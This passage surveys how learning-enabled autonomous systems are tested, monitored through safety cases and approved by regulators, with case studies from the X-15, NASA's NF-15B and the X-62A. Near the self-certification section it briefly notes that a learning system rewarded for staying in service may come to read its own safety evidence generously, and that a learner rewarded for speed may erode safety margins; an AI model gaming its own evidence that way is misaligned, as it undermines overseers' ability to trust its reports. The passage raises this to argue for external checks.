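The car's software stays the same in this example, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave updates to future work. Forgetting makes the claim that the system is "no worse than before" much harder to justify for a learned update, although a certified box of weights would help for the old task.

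Trends are a weaker basis for safety claims. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* suggests that modelling how often human drivers had to take over in successive versions may give some confidence in the next one. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) discusses the risks of relying on such extrapolations. The warning seems right for a learning system, because a single bad update can break a trend that has held for years.

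Evidence stays valid longer for parts that don't change, such as a simple fallback. Missions before an update still count as tests of the fallback, but only if it took over during them. If it takes over once in 500 deliveries, 3,000 deliveries test it about six times. An update that makes the robot drive faster also requires the fallback to make harder stops than any in those earlier missions.

The first weeks after an update are the riskiest. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes confidence bootstrapping, in which a vehicle first operates for a limited period and each safe period supports a stronger prediction about the next. This keeps exposure low while there is little evidence.

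### Testing the adaptation process

The developer can avoid most of the resets by counting a whole episode of adaptation as one trial. In each episode, the robot starts with some set of weights, conditions change, the robot adapts, and the developer records whether it stayed safe throughout. The weights differ between episodes but the learning procedure stays the same, so 3,000 episodes without a safety failure show with 95% confidence that the procedure fails in fewer than one episode in 1,000. This result also covers weights the robot hasn't learned yet. It holds only if the starting weights and changes in conditions occur about as often in the test as in service, and the count still resets if the developer alters the learning procedure.

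A robot that has adapted to painted streets for a year may react to snow differently from a new one, so the developer should start episodes from versions saved at many stages of service, each with its stored experience and alarm thresholds. The order of changes can also matter, since learning red paint before snow may leave different weights from the reverse order. With 20 saved versions and eight kinds of change, there are 160 tests of a single change, 1,280 tests of two changes in a row and 10,240 tests of three. A simulator can run all the pairs, and the developer can sample the longer sequences.

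A final score does not show most of what can go wrong in an episode, so the test should also record the smallest safety margin during adaptation, the time to recover, and whether the weights settle. Some episodes should return to the original conditions at the end to check that the robot can still handle them. Others should contain no real change, to detect a learner that adapts to noise.

### Searching for conditions that force a change

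Random sampling is a slow way to find the rare conditions in which a system has to adapt, so researchers use search algorithms to look for them. In *Search-based Generation of Waypoints for Triggering Self-Adaptations in Maritime Autonomous Vessels*, Nylænder, Arrieta and colleagues look for small changes to a ship's planned route that make it sail badly. Their tool, WPgen, works as follows:

1. It starts with a set of altered routes, each a list of points the ship must pass.
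2. A simulator sails each route.
3. WPgen scores each route on two goals, staying close to the original and producing a long path between points, which the researchers use as a sign of unstable sailing.
4. It keeps the best compromises, combines and alters them, and repeats the process for 10,000 simulated voyages.

The researchers tested three versions of WPgen, which differed in their starting routes, on a tanker and two underwater vessels. They ran each version 30 times and compared it with random search. On the tanker, all three found better compromises than random search did. On one underwater vessel, two versions beat random search, but the version that started only from slight variations of the original route did worse. On the other underwater vessel, no method was clearly better. Random search is simpler and may be enough, so a developer should try it first.

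On the tanker's best routes, 81% to 83% of the legs between points were unstable, meaning the ship kept swinging from side to side or up and down. For the underwater vessels the figure was 18% to 25%, and they failed to reach the next point on another 2% to 7% of legs. The researchers give no such percentages for random search, so these figures don't show how much instability the search added. The score is also imperfect because, as printed, it divides the length of the new path by the distance between the original points. Moving two points further apart therefore raises the score even if the ship sails straight. The vessels had no adaptive software yet, so the routes can show where adaptation should start but can't show whether it would work.

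Human behaviour is harder to vary in tests than a robot's route. *Vision Language Model-based Testing of Industrial Autonomous Mobile Robots* presents RVSG, which gives an AI model that handles images and text a labelled map of a simulated building and a safety requirement, such as keeping a safe distance from people. The model writes a scenario in which simulated people may cause the robot to violate the requirement, then revises it after each run using the recorded distances. The robot's behaviour varied more in these scenarios than in the baseline method's, which is useful for finding situations that should trigger an adaptation.

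A search for failures can keep returning the same failure in slightly different forms. Langford (2022), in *Assuring the Robustness and Resiliency of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, avoids this with a tool called Enki, which searches for conditions that make the system behave in *different* ways. In one example, a condition is a raindrop on the camera lens, with a position, size and amount of blur. Enki adds the raindrop to a set of images and records the network's accuracy and which of its neurons respond. This record is a list of numbers $b$, and its novelty is the average distance to the $k$ most similar records in an archive:

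$$\text{novelty}(b)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\lVert b-b_i\rVert.$$

Langford set $k$ to 3 and kept the 50 most novel conditions. After 30 rounds, most of the raindrops in the archive were large and near the centre of the image. They looked alike but affected the network in the most varied ways. Langford tested Enki on two networks, one that classifies small photographs and one that finds objects in street scenes. Enki's conditions covered the networks' range of behaviour more evenly than random conditions did, and caused more errors.

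Enki's experiments used networks that didn't learn during the test, but the idea is well suited to testing systems that adapt. The developer could record how long the robot took to recover, how far its weights moved and how much safety margin it lost, and then search for changes that produce new combinations of these.

None of these searches can count toward the 3,000 episodes, because they deliberately target difficult conditions. Their failure rate doesn't measure how often the robot will fail in service. The developer needs two sets of tests, one that searches for faults to fix and one that samples realistic conditions to estimate the remaining risk.

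### Grading the tests

A test suite that finds no failures may be weak. Mutation analysis checks this with mutants, copies of the software with planted faults. *UAMTERS* adapts the method to robots that detect objects with neural networks. Its mutants switch off random neurons, or blocks of neighbouring ones, while the network runs. Lu, Wu and colleagues tested networks from three robots: one that removes stickers from laptops, one that takes laptops apart and one that detects faces. They made 54 mutants of each network by varying the share of neurons switched off and the size of the blocks.

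The traditional score counts a mutant as detected if its output on at least one image reliably differs from the original network's. All three face-detection test suites scored a perfect 1.00 on this measure. The researchers' new score, which is the share of detected objects that disappeared or newly appeared in the mutants, did distinguish between the suites. For one face detector, it was 0.66 for the suite with few faces per image, 0.50 for the middle suite and 0.33 for the suite with many.

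Larger suites tend to get a higher traditional score, because one sensitive image is enough to detect a mutant. For the robot that takes laptops apart, 25 images in normal light detected 20% of the mutants, while 125 images at varied exposures detected all of them. The difference in size may explain part of that gap. Both scores compare a mutant with the original network, not with the correct answer, so a high score doesn't show that the tests would find the most dangerous errors.

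To evaluate tests of adaptation, a developer could plant faults in the learning process rather than simulate random neuron failures, which poorly represent what goes wrong when a system learns. One faulty version of the system might learn ten times too fast, another might keep old alarm thresholds after an update, and a third might restore only half of the saved weights after a rollback. If all three versions pass, the tests do not yet test adaptation.

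### The X-15 accident

Real vehicles have faults that no simulator includes, and the X-15 is a grave example. This American rocket plane made 199 flights between 1959 and 1968. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Barshi and Statler, 2015), only the third aircraft had both advanced pilot displays and an adaptive flight control system. The control system adjusted its own gains in flight, though it used no neural network.

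On 15 November 1967, an X-15 rocket plane with adaptive flight control went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. NASA traces the start of the accident to an electrical fault in an onboard experiment, which spread to the guidance and control electronics. According to The Aviationist's *That Time an X-15 Rocket Plane Entered Hypersonic Spin at Mach 5* (2017), the adaptive system set off a pitching oscillation as the aircraft fell into thicker air, and the oscillation grew until aerodynamic forces broke the aircraft apart. The pilot, Michael Adams, died. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls it the first and only aerospace flight accident to kill crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

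The adaptive system was only one of several causes of the X-15 accident. Orr, Statler and Barshi found failures in power, flight control and instruments, as well as oversights in the design of the cockpit interface. These problems affected both the aircraft and the pilot's decisions. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15 Program*, Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky reproduced the aircraft's abnormal behaviour in simulation, using a detailed model of the original controller, and offered a new controller with a mathematical proof. A proof about the controller alone would not cover a faulty experiment or a confusing display. Adaptation tests should therefore include power and sensor faults, as well as the changes the system is designed to handle.

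The accident happened on this aircraft's 65th flight. Even 64 flights without a loss would have shown only that the risk was below about 4.6% per flight.

### Neural networks that learned in flight on an F-15

Nearly forty years later, NASA let a neural network learn in flight on a heavily modified F-15 fighter. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) dates these flights to 2006–2008. A conventional controller calculated how to move the control surfaces, and the network added a correction. Eighty times a second, the software compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal model and adjusted the network's weights to reduce the difference. The network had only seven weights for pitch.

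The engineers worried most that the network would suddenly command a control surface to its limit and hold it there. The network ran on a single processor with no backup, while the conventional controller ran on four. Larson, Burken and colleagues describe the safeguards in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*. One monitor disconnected the network if the aircraft exceeded set limits. In a pre-flight test with a false pitch-up command, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried the load to about 10.5 g. In a similar roll test, the monitor did not disconnect the network.

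The engineers therefore added a "floating limiter", which held the load to about 2.3 g in the same pitch test. As Bosworth shows in *F-15 IFCS Intelligent Flight Control System*, the limiter keeps a narrow window around the network's commands, and the window can drift only slowly. It limits any sudden command to the window's edge. If the commands stay at the edge for too long, or the window reaches a fixed outer limit, the aircraft returns to conventional control.

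The engineers also limited the learning itself by capping the size of each weight and using a "dead zone" to keep the network from learning from small errors. They set each dead zone at 120% of the error they saw in fairly aggressive simulated manoeuvres with nothing wrong.

#### What the flights showed

One series of flights made the aircraft less stable by changing how its small forward wings, or canards, responded to the angle of the airflow. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, reports the phase margin, which measures how much extra lag the control loop could take before the aircraft became unstable:

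| Canard multiplier (1.0 is normal) | Phase margin without learning | Phase margin with learning |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 47.3° | 47.1° |
| −1.00 | 41.3° | 47.3° |
| −1.25 | 27.6° | 41.3° |
| −1.50 | 17.4° | 46.3° |

On a real aircraft, learning made little difference to the mildest fault but restored almost all of the margin lost to the most severe one. However, when the pilot repeated a test manoeuvre at the most severe setting, the network's weights kept changing, and one reached its limit. These changes made the aircraft follow the ideal model more closely but reduced its margin against fast oscillations. The network had no measurement of that margin, so it could keep reducing it while improving the match.

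The second fault was a tail surface stuck in one position, which halved the aircraft's response in pitch and made it roll whenever the pilot pulled the stick. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, had two pilots fly in formation and rate the handling from 1 (best) to 10. With learning switched on, pitch control generally improved, and in one case the unwanted roll fell by 30%. But one pilot ran into a rolling oscillation at two of the three stuck positions and rated sideways control a 7, compared with 3 to 4 for the same faults without learning.

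Bosworth and Williams-Hayes traced the oscillation to one weight, which fed roll signals into pitch control. A larger change in another weight would have cancelled the effect, but the roll errors were smaller than the dead zone that engineers had added for safety, so the network never learned from them. The design also had a mathematical proof that its errors and weights would stay bounded, but the proof did not rule out a bounded oscillation that a pilot can hardly fly through.

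The pilots were adapting too. One rated the stuck tail a 6 on the first attempt and a 3 on a later one, without help from the network. The pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally, which may also have changed what the network learned. Tests of a learning system that works with people should therefore vary the order of the runs and include people who are new to the fault.

Bosworth adds in his project slides that turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning, and that the only safety disconnections followed very aggressive pilot inputs. In NASA's follow-up, *Flight Test Comparison of Different Adaptive Augmentations of Fault Tolerant Control Laws*, Burken, Hanson and colleagues acknowledge the potential in the stability tests, but found little or no improvement with stuck control surfaces and a tendency towards oscillation. They then worked on an improved network.

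### The X-62A and learning between flights

The X-62A is a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test software pilots. The reported changes to its software are made on the ground between flights. On 9 December 2022, a pilot handed control to one AI system, and less than two hours after that flight the aircraft took off again with a completely different one. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that engineers could improve the software after a flight, reload it and fly again within hours.

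In less than a year, the teams went from installing the first AI agents to mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with the aircraft coming within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. They changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base. They began with defensive manoeuvres and moved on to nose-to-nose attacks later, so an early fault would have been less likely to cause harm. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* calls these flights the first use of machine-learning-based autonomy in flight-critical systems. NASA's network had learned in flight long before, but it only corrected a human pilot's commands.

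In a later campaign, the X-62A flew 27 autonomous intercepts over eight flights with an infrared sensor, as Military Aerospace's *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed* reports.

These flights are good evidence that a team can revise learned software quickly and still fly it under supervision, but much weaker evidence about its failure rate. Even if the software had never changed, 21 flights without an accident would only show that the failure rate was below 13%. Because an average of nearly 5,000 lines changed per flight, the developer can hardly treat the flights as 21 trials of one system. They also provide no direct evidence about learning in flight, because engineers could examine every change before take-off.

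### Newer trials of learning in operation

The small robots and drones already described are more recent examples of machines that learn in operation. The quadrotor with extra payload updated its motion model in flight, whereas the RAPTOR drones adapted only through changes in their network's memory. The *Real-DRL* robot's 20 training episodes lasted five minutes in total, and even 20 episodes without a failure would only show that the failure rate was below 14%.

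Those trials were designed to show that fast adaptation works, and they did. Measuring how often it goes wrong requires far more episodes. These accumulate slowly on the street, because a delivery on familiar pavement doesn't test adaptation. If each robot in a fleet of 100 met one new condition a month, the fleet would need two and a half years to complete 3,000 episodes.

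## Keeping the safety case current and obtaining approval

A fleet that needs years to collect 3,000 episodes will go through many updates in that time, and the streets where it operates will change too. Without revision, the safety case will soon describe an outdated version of the robot. Engineers have therefore developed ways to revise the safety case using operating data, while regulators decide how much a system may change without a new approval.

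### Claims tied to measurements

Developers connect the safety case to daily operation through safety performance indicators, which UL 4600, a US safety standard for autonomous products, requires. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator belongs to a particular claim and compares a measured quantity with a threshold. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false, but a claim can also fail in ways that its indicator doesn't measure.

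The water heater had both problems on the ninth day after its second update, when the outflow crossed the indicator's limit of 88 °C. A small safety argument for the heater would then look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Indicator | Status after day nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top claim: the outflow never stays above 90 °C for more than 2 seconds | Claims A, B and C | Time above 90 °C | Supported only while the fallback is in control |
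| A: the new setting keeps the outflow at or below 87.0 °C | The update check's calculations | Highest outflow of the day | Withdrawn |
| B: the flow and inlet temperature stay within the tested range | Readings from the flow meter and inlet sensor | None that would reveal a wrong reading | In doubt, and later found false |
| C: the fallback keeps the outflow below 90 °C | Calculation for a fixed power, with a mechanical flow switch | Outflow while the fallback is in control | Still supported |

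The indicator for claim A raised the alarm, but the calculations behind A were correct for the tested range. The fault was in B, because the flow meter was wrong. A developer who looked only at A might have retrained the network unnecessarily, so Ratiu and colleagues want engineers to find the root cause of every violation before choosing a response. The old approved setting also depended on B, so it lost its support at the same time. The heater could still rely on the fallback, which didn't use the meter.

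UL 4600 requires developers to use leading indicators, which warn of harm before it happens, as well as lagging indicators, which record it afterward. The 88 °C limit is a leading indicator. A scalding injury would also have disproved the top claim, but it is a lagging indicator because a user has already been hurt.

Each update adds evidence and makes some old evidence obsolete. UL 4600 requires developers to record which version of a component produced each measurement, and to consider with every software update whether the indicators need to change. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), an update that stays within a component's agreed interface may need only local re-assurance, while a change to the boundary between components can invalidate several claims. New gains for the heater affect only the evidence for A. If the network also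 began to estimate the flow instead of reading the meter, the developer would need new evidence for B.

The developer should decide before deployment when a claim loses its support:

- Its indicator crosses the threshold.
- The system leaves the conditions that the evidence covers.
- The evidence has expired, or comes from a version that is no longer running.
- The monitor that supplies the evidence stops reporting. A dead monitor reports no violations, which can easily look like good news.

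Ratiu and colleagues list possible responses ranging from driving more slowly, through more frequent maintenance and a smaller operational domain, to grounding the whole fleet. A large fleet leaves less time to choose a response, because a thousand robots together meet a rare hazard a thousand times as often as one robot.

Nobody can attach an indicator to every claim in a large safety case. Ratiu and colleagues therefore propose "meta-SPIs", which monitor the indicators themselves. One kind detects losses that occur without a violation of any indicator lower in the argument. If the heater's outflow passed 90 °C on a day when every other indicator was normal, the developer would know that an indicator was missing or too lenient. The idea is at an early stage, and this kind of meta-SPI reveals the problem only after the loss.

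### How far confidence should fall

Run-time monitors usually report only whether the system has violated a constraint, as *CUBICS* (2026) notes. Herd and Heinemann (2026), in *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, turn such reports into a number for each claim. They divide an opinion about a claim into belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1. With $r$ observations in favour and $s$ against,

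$$b=\frac{r}{r+s+2},\qquad d=\frac{s}{r+s+2},\qquad u=\frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

Their example is a neural network that detects traffic cones at motorway roadworks. In testing, it found 2,334 cones and missed 106, so the belief in its performance claim is 0.956, the disbelief 0.043 and the uncertainty 0.001. In operation, a monitor checks camera frames in groups of ten and counts a frame as a violation if the network misses at least half of the cones within a set distance. One violation in a group gives the indicator a belief of 0.75, a disbelief of 0.083 and an uncertainty of 0.167.

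If the developer simply added those ten frames to the test results, belief in the claim would hardly move, from 0.9558 to 0.9555. Herd and Heinemann wanted a violation to have an immediate effect, so they update the opinion $\omega$ in two stages:

$$\omega'=\neg\,\omega^{\text{SPI}}\boxtimes\left(\omega\oplus\omega^{\text{SPI}}\right).$$

The operation $\oplus$ adds the new evidence, and $\boxtimes$ then moves belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in the indicator. If the share that moves is equal to that disbelief, 8.3%, belief in the claim falls to 0.876. About 440 groups without a violation would then be needed to restore it. (Herd and Heinemann add extra uncertainty to the starting opinion, which makes recovery faster.)

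The rule deliberately departs from ordinary probability, so an assessor shouldn't read 0.876 as the chance that the detector is good enough. The rule is better suited to triggering a response. In the simulations, belief dropped when violations occurred and then recovered slowly, as intended.

The monitor needs more work. It counts a frame without cones as a success, so a long drive on an empty motorway increases confidence in the detector without testing whether it can find cones. Its threshold is also so lenient that a network missing 40% of the cones in every frame would never cause a violation, even though the claim rests on a 95.7% detection rate. A developer can address both problems by counting only frames that contain cones and comparing the total number missed with the test result. The monitor also relies on the simulator's perfect knowledge of where the cones are, which no real car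 has and which is harder to replace.

### From a weaker claim to a higher risk

An indicator can identify a false claim without showing how much more dangerous the system has become. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) therefore connects the measurements to a model of how accidents happen. It defines dynamic assurance as continued, justified confidence that a system is operating at its approved level of risk.

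Their main concern is practical drift. Operators relax a safeguard to save time, nothing bad happens, and they relax another. The system still appears safe while its safety margins shrink. A learner that is rewarded for speed could drift in the same way.

The example is an aircraft that taxis with the help of a camera and a neural network. One safeguard disengages the network when its position estimates can't be trusted. Denney and Pai calculate the effect of relaxing this safeguard as follows.

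1. The safeguard worked in 24 of 32 flight tests before deployment, so its estimated reliability is $24/32=0.75$.
2. In service, the operator lets the aircraft drift further off the centreline before the safeguard acts. By the original definition, it then fails in 4 of 10 taxi operations. The combined estimate is $(24+6)/(32+10)\approx0.71$.
3. These failures also suggest that something obscures the runway markings more often than expected. That estimate rises from 0.05 to 0.067.
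4. With both new values, the estimated probability of leaving the side of the runway rises from 1.6 to 2.4 in 100,000, an increase of 49%.

The risk stays in the official "low" category, so a developer who checked only the category would miss the increase. When the operator also delays emergency braking, the probability reaches 24 in 100,000, or 15 times the baseline, and this can happen before any aircraft has left a runway.

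Step 2 works only because the engineers keep the original definition of a failure after the operator relaxes the safeguard. If they changed the definition too, the four failures would no longer appear in the record.

The numbers are illustrative, and ten operations are too few for a firm conclusion. Denney and Pai set the indicator's limit at two failures in ten, but a safeguard that still worked 75% of the time would exceed that limit in 47% of samples of ten and fail four or more times in 22%. The combined estimate also treats the flight tests as evidence about the safeguard now in service. If a learned update had replaced the safeguard, only the ten operations would count, and the estimate would be 0.6.

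Many run-time methods are weakly linked to the proofs and tests from before deployment, according to *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025). Its proposed framework would update both kinds of evidence together as the system evolves.

### Using the safety case to control the robot

A robot can also respond by itself when a claim in its safety case no longer holds. Langford and colleagues built the *MoDALAS* framework to let a small rover do this. The rover's safety argument includes the claim that it still meets its requirements when conditions change. The evidence for that claim is a goal model, a tree of requirements that the rover evaluates while it drives.

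Some of those requirements depend on how well the rover's object detector works. A second neural network, called a behaviour oracle, receives the same camera image and predicts how much the conditions will reduce the share of objects the detector finds.

| Predicted reduction | Rating | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 5% | Little impact | Normal rules |
| 5% to 10% | Degraded | Drive more slowly and keep further from objects |
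| 10% or more | Compromised | Stop |

Suppose the rover enters a cloud of dust on a building site. The oracle changes its rating to "degraded", and the requirements for normal driving no longer suffice. The managing system then looks for a prepared response whose conditions match the violation. Once the rover has slowed down and moved farther from nearby objects, it meets its requirements and the claim is supported again.

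A related framework, AC-ROS, evaluates the safety argument directly. Each piece of evidence is a formula over current data, such as the time since the rover last visited each point on its patrol. If the top claim fails, the rover picks a change from a prepared list. AC-ROS assumes that engineers have prepared a change for every combination of violations, which is demanding because 20 separate checks can fail in more than a million combinations.

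Both designs restrict the robot to responses that engineers chose beforehand, which are much easier to assure than newly learned behaviour. But the MoDALAS oracle is itself a learned component. In Langford's demonstration, it was prepared for rain, dust clouds and lens flare but not for red paint, so it might wrongly rate the detector as reliable.

The formulas are also safety-critical. Langford's design requires a friction reading of 2 newtons and treats anything down to 1.5 as partly acceptable, but the printed code gives a full score to any reading of at least 0.5. A rover running that code could report perfect evidence of good braking on a slippery floor. The model also counts the braking requirement as met if the friction and tyre-pressure checks each score above 0.5. This flexibility suits requirements that a system can safely miss for a while, so it is poorly suited to braking.

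### Can a system certify itself?

Fisher, Collins and colleagues, in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, propose a limited form of self-certification in which the system checks whether it is still within the bounds under which an independent body certified it. They do not expect the system to approve itself for new conditions.

To do this, the system needs a safety model that describes those bounds and a self model that describes its parts and their current health. For example, a drone might have to report its flight status at least once a second. If its antenna breaks, the self model changes, and a monitor warns that the drone may no longer meet the requirement. The decision-making software then looks for another way to comply. If only the receiving function has failed, the drone can still send its reports and keep flying. If it can't send them, it may have to make an emergency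 landing.

The example also shows why engineers must verify the monitors. Fisher and colleagues define a working antenna as one that can both send and receive. Their monitor treats a broken antenna as proof that the drone can't send, but under that definition a broken antenna might still send. Here the mistake would only cause a false alarm, but a similar one elsewhere could hide a real violation. Fisher and colleagues expect engineers to write the first monitors by hand, because safety cases are long, informal documents that software can't easily translate. The architecture is a proposal and hasn't been tested on a real system.

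Even a correct monitor is misleading if it reports only "within bounds" or "out of bounds". *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, traces the gaps in safety arguments for AI to underlying causes of uncertainty. It proposes extensions to conventional methods that together may narrow those gaps.

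Burton and McDermid (2023) argue in *Closing the gaps* that engineers can reach a tolerable level of risk only if they acknowledge where the uncertainty comes from and how well they can measure and limit it. They distinguish uncertainty about what safe behaviour is, about how the technology will perform, and about whether the safety argument is complete and valid. For the heater, a report that acknowledges uncertainty would be much more useful to a regulator than the word "safe". It would give the calculated maximum of 87.0 °C and state that this figure depends on an unchecked flow meter and does not cover inlet temperatures above 30 °C.

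Critics can object that a system shouldn't judge its own evidence. The heater could not have reported its faulty meter, because its model didn't include that fault. Burton and McDermid call this ontological uncertainty, where a model completely omits something relevant, and conclude that resolving it requires measures from outside the system. If a learning system scores higher by staying in service, training may also favour generous readings of the evidence.

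The objection is decisive against a system that renews its own approval, but much weaker against one that can only withdraw it. A robot that wrongly withdraws a claim will usually only stop unnecessarily. It can still wrongly conclude that it is within bounds, so the developer also needs checks that don't depend on the robot, such as inspections, a separate sensor and reports from the public. Only people outside the system should be able to restore a withdrawn claim.

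### Medical devices: changes agreed in advance

Fisher and colleagues point out that certification is a legal assessment. It shows that an authority considers a system's risk acceptable, but doesn't guarantee that the system is safe. For a system that changes, the authority must also decide which future versions its approval covers.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some of those versions in advance. Since December 2022, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has allowed a manufacturer to submit a predetermined change control plan with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new application. The agency's guidance for AI-enabled devices, final since December 2024, recommends that the plan contain:

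- a description of the modifications, including whether software or a person will apply them and whether every device will receive the same change;
- a modification protocol, which sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each version, with acceptance criteria fixed beforehand;
- an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, individually and together.

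The device must stay within its intended use, and a change outside the plan generally needs a new application. The plan can include automatic changes and changes that differ between sites, so the FDA allows a device to learn while in use, within a declared range.

A similar plan for the water heater would state the permitted range of gains, use the update check as its protocol, and assess how a new setting behaves when the tap is half closed. It could not cover a change whose effects the manufacturer cannot describe, such as what the network might learn from a new kind of heating element.

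One real example is Caption Guidance, software that helps medical staff without specialist training take ultrasound images of the heart. The FDA authorised it in February 2020 and, according to the agency's January 2021 AI action plan, the manufacturer used a predetermined change control plan for future modifications. This is a good precedent for approving changes in advance, but only a modest one for robots, because a cardiologist still assesses the images and can catch many errors before they affect treatment, whereas nobody can catch a parcel robot's misjudgement of a kerb before the robot acts on it.

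### Machinery in the European Union

The EU Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) applies from 20 January 2027. It allows machines with "self-evolving behaviour", but manufacturers have to limit what can evolve. In their risk assessment, they must include hazards they can foresee from the machine's intended evolution and set the limits of each safety function. Neither the machine nor its operator may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, including while the machine is learning.

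The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. For software that performs safety functions, the manufacturer must also provide a log of the versions installed after sale, kept available for five years, and a record of safety-related decisions, kept available for one year.

The strictest procedure applies when a self-evolving system that uses machine learning performs a safety function. The manufacturer then can't assess the product alone and needs a notified body, an independent organisation that an EU country has authorised to assess products. The regulation therefore gives designers a reason to keep safety functions separate from the parts that learn. For example, a factory robot that learns faster routes while a fixed controller prevents collisions may avoid this procedure,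 because the learned part performs no safety function.

The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving", so a manufacturer whose model learned before sale and stays fixed afterwards should ask early whether the term covers the model.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, also allows systems to keep learning after sale. A provider of a high-risk AI system needs a new conformity assessment after any "substantial modification". Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment.

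This resembles the FDA's plan, but the Act gives much less detail about how narrowly the provider must describe the changes. An assessor would learn almost nothing from a description such as "The detector will adapt to new streets." If the description included a range of permitted weights, a test procedure and a maximum error, the assessor could check whether it covered a later change.

Under Article 15, developers of systems that continue to learn must also eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become inputs for later operation. This happens on a small scale when a classifier labels the upside-down 6 as a 9 and stores it as training data.

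As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the high-risk uses it lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. Because the dates are subject to revision, developers should check the current consolidated text. The Act's detailed requirements don't apply directly to aircraft and road vehicles. Instead, EU lawmakers are to take those requirements into account in the rules for each sector.

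### Aviation

Civil aviation authorities are much more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 concept paper offers guidance for models that finish learning before approval, and leaves learning in operation for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap similarly treats learning in operation as a research topic.

The aviation standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. Their committee chose to start with models that engineers train offline and then freeze. A developer can follow the process for each retrained version, but it offers no way to get approval for weights that change in flight.

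NASA's F-15 doesn't contradict this, because it was a research aircraft with test pilots on board. The exclusion still allows some adaptation in flight, because a network with frozen weights can adapt if it has a memory, as the RAPTOR drones did. However, an assessor can't treat such a network as an ordinary fixed model.

### Road vehicles

For road vehicles, UL 4600 is a standard for building and assessing a safety case. It doesn't prescribe a particular technology, so a developer could in principle use it for a car that learns, if the argument and indicators cover each change. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, gives guidance on the safety of AI in road vehicles throughout the AI's life, including operation. Following either document does not give a developer permission to operate a car or to change one already in service.

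In the EU and other places that apply UN Regulation No. 156, a vehicle manufacturer must have an approved system for managing software updates. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer must determine whether it affects anything the authorities assessed when they approved the vehicle type. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority. Each vehicle's approved software must also be identifiable, which would be hard if every car kept changing its own model's weights.

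In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal safety standards, without approval before sale. Regulators act afterwards, mainly through investigations and recalls. States can add permits of their own, as California does for driverless cars. A company therefore has more freedom to change its software, but a regulator may find the change inadequate once the cars are already on the road, as happened to Waymo.

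| Field | Is learning in use allowed? | What happens when the system changes |
|---|---|---|
| Medical devices, US | Within a declared range | No new application if the change follows the authorised plan |
| Machinery, EU | Within limits from the risk assessment | Safety functions may not change in a hazardous way; learned ones need outside assessment |
| High-risk AI, EU | Yes, with the exemption limited to changes fixed in advance | Other substantial changes need a new assessment |
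| Civil aviation, EU and US | Excluded from current guidance | Each retrained version goes through assurance again |
| Road vehicles, UN rules | No specific route | The manufacturer assesses each update and may need a new approval |
| Road vehicles, US | No general federal ban | The manufacturer is responsible, and regulators can order a recall |
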